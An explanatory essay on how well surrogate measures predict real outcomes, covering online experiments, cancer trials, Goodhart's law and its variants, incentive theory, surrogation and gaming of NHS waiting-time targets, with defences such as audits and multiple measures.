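Online companies face a similar choice between acting early and waiting. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is an early measurement of the outcome itself. For example, a company might use the number of daily users after a week to predict the number after six months.

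Much of the published support comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used a simple form of the surrogate index to forecast each version's average effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data. The forecast led to the same launch decision as the actual 63-day result about 95% of the time.

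Most versions made no clear difference, so a high rate of agreement was easy to reach. The forecast found 65% of the versions that the two-month results favoured, and 79% of its picks were among them. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that the two-month results favoured only about one version in ten, so a company that never launched anything would have agreed with those results about 90% of the time.

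The forecast may still be worth using. Following it would never have led Netflix to choose a version that proved significantly harmful at two months. Netflix would need about 1/0.65, or 1.5, times as many two-week tests as two-month tests to find the same number of good versions, but it could run up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra tests cost little and that Netflix doesn't run out of good ideas.

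Some early results have been in the opposite direction from the final outcome. The table combines cases from Sigerson and colleagues with earlier work from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users | More activity after a month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | Less activity after two years |
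| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| Pinterest added notification badges | 7% more daily users | 2.5% more daily users |

In the Facebook test, the filters against clickbait and sites that exist mainly to show advertisements mattered most. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that removing them was good for activity.

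A test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggests how this can happen. When Microsoft deliberately made the results worse, users refined their searches more to complete the same task, but gradually came back less often. The early rise in activity was a sign of worse service. The workshop's participants also expected reversals in some pricing experiments and when games raise revenue in ways that drive players away.

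### Why the records differ

An obvious explanation is that online companies often use an early measurement of the final outcome as the surrogate, while medical researchers compare different quantities. At Netflix the surrogate and the outcome overlap, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Suppose a change adds one minute of viewing a day for the first 14 days. It would lower the 63-day average only if it then reduced viewing by more than 14/49 of a minute, or about 17 seconds, a day over the other 49 days.

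Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used the first 20 days of experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, to predict the effect on day 55 alone. Across 196 experiments, treatment effects varied much less over time than the outcomes did. Early effects can therefore be informative even when the later measure doesn't include them. But an early reading of the same measure can also mislead, as it did at Facebook, where the effect on activity after a month was in the opposite direction from the effect after two years.

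How far ahead a surrogate has to predict probably matters too. Netflix's forecast extended only seven weeks beyond its data, whereas the reversal at Facebook appeared between one month and two years. A comparison that ended after 63 days might have missed the reversal. Cancer researchers often need to predict survival years ahead, and patients may take several other treatments in the meantime.

The two fields also test different kinds of intervention. Most online experiments make small changes to a service that people already use, and many have no detectable effect. A new drug, like the heart drugs, may have side effects that the surrogate doesn't measure. The workshop's participants generally thought that even an online surrogate works only for experiments like those it was built from, so a forecast based on tests of notifications could mislead a team that is changing how posts are ranked.

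Finally, researchers in the two fields often mean different things by agreement. Suppose three drugs delay progression by two, four and six months, and lengthen life by three, one and two months. The surrogate predicts the right sign for all three drugs, but *R*² is only 0.25, and the drug that delays progression least lengthens life most. Pinterest's badges also count as agreement on sign, although the effect shrank by almost two-thirds. Agreement on sign may be enough for a company deciding whether to keep a feature, but NICE also needs to know the size of the effect to judge whether the extra months of life are worth the price.

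Even within medicine, whether a surrogate counts as a good predictor depends on the standard used. In trials of advanced melanoma, *Predicting overall survival benefit in previously untreated, unresectable or metastatic melanoma* found an *R*² of 0.55 or 0.66, depending on the method. That correlation was too weak to meet IQWiG's standard but would count as good or excellent under one rating scheme. About 96% of the survival results fell within the predicted ranges, but a wide range can contain the right result and still be little help in choosing a treatment.

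Differences in standards probably don't fully explain the contrast between the two fields. Cancer surrogates have often improved without any demonstrated gain in survival, while the workshop's participants considered online reversals rare. The council's reading programme has something in common with both. A test after a month may predict next summer's reading scores fairly well, but using those scores to predict pupils' adult lives is more like using tumour shrinkage to predict survival.

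### How seldom anyone measures the final outcome

The evidence on how well surrogates predict final outcomes is incomplete, partly because researchers often don't measure the true outcome. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reports that the share of cancer drug trials with overall survival as their main measure fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025. Data on the surrogate can be missing too. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* found that only 14 of 57 trials reported late-stage cancers consistently when a surrogate would have been most useful.

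Survival results can also be hard to interpret, because patients receive other treatments after the trial drug stops working. In 2025, the head of the FDA's drug centre asked companies to avoid *crossover*, in which patients in the comparison group later receive the new drug, because it can hide an effect on survival. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) argues that crossover is essential in some prostate cancer trials. Those trials tested whether drugs that had already lengthened life in late-stage disease were better given earlier. If patients in the comparison group never get the drug, the trial compares giving it early with never giving it, and will probably exaggerate the benefit of starting early. This argument is compatible with the FDA request, which concerns whether a drug works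 at all.

The FDA has begun to ask for more evidence. Its draft *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends ways to assess survival in randomised cancer trials, including as a safety check when survival isn't the main measure. BioCentury (2025) reports that the agency also plans to compare surrogates with clinical outcomes in past accelerated approvals.

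Long online experiments are even scarcer. Sigerson and colleagues say that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months. Companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, especially obvious failures, and to save long tests for important changes, so the long tests are a poor sample of what they try. The workshop's participants suspected that published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make interesting papers. But they acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce, so their view that reversals are rare relies heavily on their own experience.

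They recommended running at least some long experiments, because even a few can help a company check a surrogate it already uses. To build a new surrogate from experiments alone, a company needs at least one long experiment for each early measure in the forecast, and many companies have too few.

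## What happens when the surrogate becomes the target

Unlike a tumour, a teacher can react to being measured. If the council ties teachers' pay to reading scores, they have a reason to raise the scores in any way they can, including ways that don't help pupils read. A score that predicted later results well when nobody had much to gain from it may then predict them badly. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it.

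### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target a surrogate, the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with total incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that when the authorities try to control something by means of a statistical relationship, the relationship "will tend to collapse". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant this as a humorous aside and had only limited evidence for it.

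In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it describes. One of his examples was American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed. These practices made the figure less accurate and the police worse at their job.

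The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities. As McIntyre (2000) notes, Strathern was following a discussion by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart had said only that relationships "tend" to collapse. It also leaves out Campbell's second claim, that the activity itself suffers. A measure can stop being useful without that happening. If every pupil learns to read well enough to get full marks, the test no longer distinguishes between pupils, but the school has done what the council wanted.

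### Selecting on noise

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can weaken the link between a measure and a goal. The simplest, *regressional*, doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour.

Suppose the council is choosing among many reading programmes, and each programme's trial score is its true value plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with the same variance. One programme scores 4 points above average. Value and error vary equally, so neither is likelier to account for the high score, and the best guess is that each contributed 2 points. In general, a programme that scores *m* above average has an expected value of

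*m* × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

above average. A council that expects the full 4 points will on average be disappointed by 2, even though the test doesn't favour any programme.

It should still choose the highest scorer if all the scores are equally reliable, since a programme that scores 6 has an expected value of 3 and one that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest form of the problem to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can make the correction. The correction can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. A programme that scored only 3 in a larger trial, with a quarter of the error variance, has an expected value of 3/1.25, or 2.4, so it is a better choice than the programme that scored 4.

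Selection also makes the measure less informative about the options that remain. Across all the programmes in this example, the correlation between score and value is 0.71, but among the 2.3% with the highest scores it is only about 0.32. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that with normal distributions this correlation approaches zero as the cut-off rises, even if value and error are related. But if value varies more than error, the expected value of the selected options keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form of Goodhart's law.

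### When large errors are common

This result depends on large errors being very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Suppose the quality of schools is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ninety-nine schools in 100 report their quality exactly, but a clerical mistake adds 6 to the score of the other one. Schools that score above 2 have an average quality of about 1.64. Raising the cut-off to 4 lowers the average to only 0.07, because almost all the schools above it are there by mistake.

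In this example, a cut-off well above 6 would start to select good schools again, because no error adds more than 6. But if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution, the options above any cut-off, however high, may owe their scores mainly to error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a *strong* law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error determines which law applies.

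El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis assumed that the error was independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and constructed a case in which low-value options tend to have the largest errors. In one version, the options that score above a high cut-off *m* have an average value of roughly 1/*m*², compared with 1 across all options. A cut-off of 20 selects options worth about 1/400 on average, so aiming for the highest scores finds nearly the worst options. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the value fall faster in this case, because a large error is then a surer sign of a low value.

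These results describe what happens as selection becomes increasingly strict. A council choosing among five programmes is far from that limit, but a computer searching through millions of designs might be near it. People who rely on a surrogate usually can't observe the true value or the error, so it is also hard for them to know in advance which result applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how often heavy tails occur in practice.

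### Extreme cases, mistaken causes and gaming

In the *extremal* mechanism, the measure reaches a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Height helps basketball players, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a glandular disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Pupils who read for an extra twenty minutes a day may do better at school, but the council can infer little from that about pupils who read for an extra six hours. *Embedded Agency* points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than selection on noise because the relationship can change sharply.

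The *causal* mechanism operates when someone changes the measure without changing the goal. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. Students then ask more questions, but some waste the class's time. Curiosity had presumably led students both to ask and to learn, and the marks don't make anyone more curious. This kind of mistake doesn't require students to exploit the measure. The surrogate paradox, for instance, can occur when nobody is aiming at the surrogate.

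In the remaining mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *adversarial*, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, paid contractors according to how much individual pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test and defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. They had met the contract's criterion, but most people considered what they did a scandal.

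The four mechanisms often occur together, and not everyone thinks they belong under one name. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that selection on noise doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The second objection is fair, since a contractor who leaks answers and a teacher who spends less time on music need different remedies. The first is less convincing, because the central banks had picked the measures of the money supply with the steadiest records, and part of that steadiness was probably luck. Some of the relationships would have weakened even if banks and their customers hadn't changed their behavior.

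### Paying for the part that can be measured

A teacher who would never leak an answer may still neglect whatever the test leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some. Workers on a fixed salary still do some of everything, because up to a point they don't mind working. A bonus for the measured task makes them do more of it and, if the tasks compete for the same time or energy, less of the others.

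Suppose a bonus leads a teacher to spend more time on tested skills. Each extra hour is worth $30 to the pupils but takes half an hour from class discussion, which is worth $60 an hour. The net gain is $30 − ½ × $60 = $0, so the best bonus is zero even if the test measures the tested skills perfectly. If discussion is worth more than $60 an hour, any bonus does harm.

With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

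*α* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *rcσ*²).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and *k* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance of the error in the measure, and *c* is how quickly extra measured work becomes burdensome. The best bonus is smaller when the measure is noisier, because the worker's pay then depends more on luck. Displacement can make the best bonus zero or negative. But if better reading makes discussion easier, *k* is negative, and rewarding reading improves both, which strengthens the case for a bonus.

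Holmström and Milgrom also suggested separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't. The council could pay a reading tutor partly by results and keep classroom teachers on a salary. This would help only if the tutor's pupils don't miss the discussions.

*Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, reports a randomised trial of such rewards in Kenyan primary schools. Teachers in some schools could win prizes based on their pupils' exam scores, with a penalty for pupils who missed the exam. More pupils sat the exams and scores on them rose, but scores on other exams, which didn't count towards the prizes, neither rose nor fell. The teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but didn't come to work more often or set more homework. The prizes therefore seem to have achieved little rather than done damage.

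A larger trial in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman had a better result. Pupils whose teachers could earn bonuses for mathematics and language scores also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. The model predicts this when *k* is negative, so the effect of test-based pay seems to depend on what teachers do to raise the scores.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

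In *surrogation*, people come to treat a measure as if it were the goal, whereas people who game a measure know that the two differ. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by how many of its products each customer had. Employees gamed the measure by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argued in 2019 that surrogation had meanwhile occurred among the bank's managers, who let this cross-selling figure replace the strategy it stood for.

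Tayler had studied this earlier with Willie Choi and Gary Hecht, in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their experiments, participants acted as managers with a strategy to carry out and measures of how well they were doing. The experimenters varied how pay depended on the measures and looked at whether participants chose what was best for the strategy or for the measure. Participants tended to favour the measure, even when this worked against the strategy. The tendency was stronger when their pay depended on the measure, but less so if it depended on several measures instead of one. It persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive, and even when maximising the measure would cost participants money. Gaming can't explain that, because participants who only wanted money would have stopped.

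In a 2013 follow-up, the same researchers found less surrogation among participants who had helped to select the strategy. Taking part in discussions without making the choice didn't have the same effect. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that participants who could explain their decisions in writing distorted those decisions less and were less prone to surrogation. Tayler and other colleagues later found that people may start to treat a measure as the goal merely because someone shows it to them, even if they know it affects their pay no more than other measures do. None of these studies repeated the original experiment exactly, and Tayler took part in several, so the finding would benefit from more independent replication.

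Surrogation may sometimes be useful. In a study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that executives designed displays of key figures so that their staff would treat the figures as the strategy. Managers believed that good displays improved performance, although their belief is weaker evidence than measured results. A junior employee can reasonably follow a well-chosen figure without thinking about the strategy every day, as long as someone else checks that following it still helps the strategy.

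The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related change, *value capture*, in which people with rich and subtle values adopt a simplified version, often a score, that their surroundings supply. Suppose the retired accountant who joined a choir starts using an app that tracks her streak of daily practice. Leaving the app running while she cooks would be gaming it, and taking a long streak as proof that she sings well would be surrogation. In value capture, she may know that the streak isn't the same as good singing and still come to care about it more than about the music or the company. Reminding her what the number was for may then make no difference, because her values have changed.

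Nguyen objects that institutions design scores to be easy to compare across many people, so a score is unlikely to suit any one person's life. The accountant has let the app's designers decide what her singing is for, instead of working out for herself what singing well involves. But someone who had no interest in exercise may be better off after coming to care about a daily step count. Nguyen has also praised games, whose players take up a simple goal for an evening and then put it aside. He would worry more if the accountant could no longer put her score aside.

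### A target that hospitals gamed

From 2001 the British government gave each public health organisation in England a yearly star rating, based largely on targets, and managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the reported improvements with evidence of gaming. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, virtually nobody on an English waiting list had reportedly waited more than a year for planned hospital admission. In the other UK countries, which had no such ratings, the share who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

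Some of the improvement was false. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and a third of ambulance services had "corrected" slower times to less than eight. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department was sure it could see them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

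Patient surveys suggest that waits did become shorter, but that the official figures exaggerated how short they were. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients said they had been, up from 69% two years earlier. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real, or to what extent a decline in care elsewhere had offset it.

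Later research examined whether the four-hour target had helped patients. Hospitals initially had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours, and later 95% (NBER, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*). *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used the spike in departures just before the deadline to estimate how long those patients would have waited without it. The target shortened the stays of affected patients by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and to admit more of them. Mortality among these patients fell by 14%, even though such changes look at first like a distortion of medical judgement.

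Mortality over the full year after the visit fell proportionally less, from 9% to 8.7%, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the British research institute IFS. That still amounted to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to other treatments the health service pays for. In a VoxEU article, the researchers report that mortality fell more in groups whose waits fell more, but not in groups whose admissions rose more. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't prove that shorter waits saved the lives.

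These findings are compatible with those of Bevan and Hood. Hospitals could misreport waiting times much more easily than deaths, so reported waiting times became a worse guide to performance even as patients benefited from the effort to shorten waits. Evidence of gaming alone therefore does not show that a target has failed. Waiting is probably bad in itself for emergency patients, so the four-hour target gave even a manager who cared only about the rating a reason to do something useful. The target for new eye appointments did harm because the hospital could meet it by taking appointments from patients who needed them more.

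### Defences and their costs

Manheim reviews ways to make measures harder to distort. Most of them make a measure harder to understand or make it seem less fair.

| Defence | How it can help | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | Neglecting one part of the goal lowers at least one score | People may not know what to concentrate on |
| Keep the measure secret | Nobody can prepare for it specifically | People may distrust it, and secrets leak |
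| Choose the measures or their weights afterwards | Evaluators can drop a measure that people gamed | Evaluators may favour their friends, and feedback comes late |
| Choose measures at random | Gaming any one of them pays less | Rewards depend partly on luck |
| Set a standard to meet, not a score to maximise | There is less pressure to reach extreme scores | People have little reason to do better than the standard |
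| Add human judgement | A judge can notice an evasion that no rule anticipated | Judges disagree and have aims of their own |

Using several measures helps most when their errors have different causes. In the earlier example, a programme that scored 4 above average on one test had an expected value of 2. If it averages 4 on two tests with independent errors, the error variance halves and the expected value rises to 4/1.5, or about 2.7. A second test adds much less if teachers can prepare pupils for both in the same way. Manheim points out that testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat in all of them, and that it also takes up more teaching time. Bevan and Hood draw on Holmström and Milgrom to argue that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

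An audit can reveal whether the numbers are true, but only if someone is willing to check. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically checked the data behind the star ratings. When auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Goodhart noted that authorities that have set a target often want to show that it has been met, so they may overlook manipulation. Independent checks therefore matter, and in Texarkana an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were doing. Bevan and Hood also recommend visits in person, partly because staff often tell inspectors things that don't appear in the statistics.

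The council could audit its reading scores by giving a different test to a random sample of pupils, with no reward attached to the results. If scores rose on the official test but not on the other, as in Kenya, the council would have good reason to suspect that teachers were preparing pupils for the official test rather than teaching them to read.

Even a good measure may need replacing. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for testing AI systems, marked a solution as correct if it passed fixed tests. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI (September 2026), reports that OpenAI judged in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in AI models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. *FrontierCode 2.0*, by the coding company Cognition (October 2026), instead grades a change by whether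 the project's maintainer would accept it. This is closer to what a software project needs, but harder to check mechanically.

Revising a target can discourage people from doing their best. Soviet planners based each year's production targets on the previous year's output, so factory managers learned to exceed their targets only slightly. If the council raises its reading target after every good year, teachers will have a similar reason to hold back. The council could avoid this by fixing the target for several years and announcing in advance when it will review the measure.

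The council can also keep the test and drop the reward. Manheim recommends abandoning a measure as an incentive when the distortion would do more harm than the extra effort does good. Teachers could still use the scores to find pupils who are falling behind, and would have less reason to inflate them.
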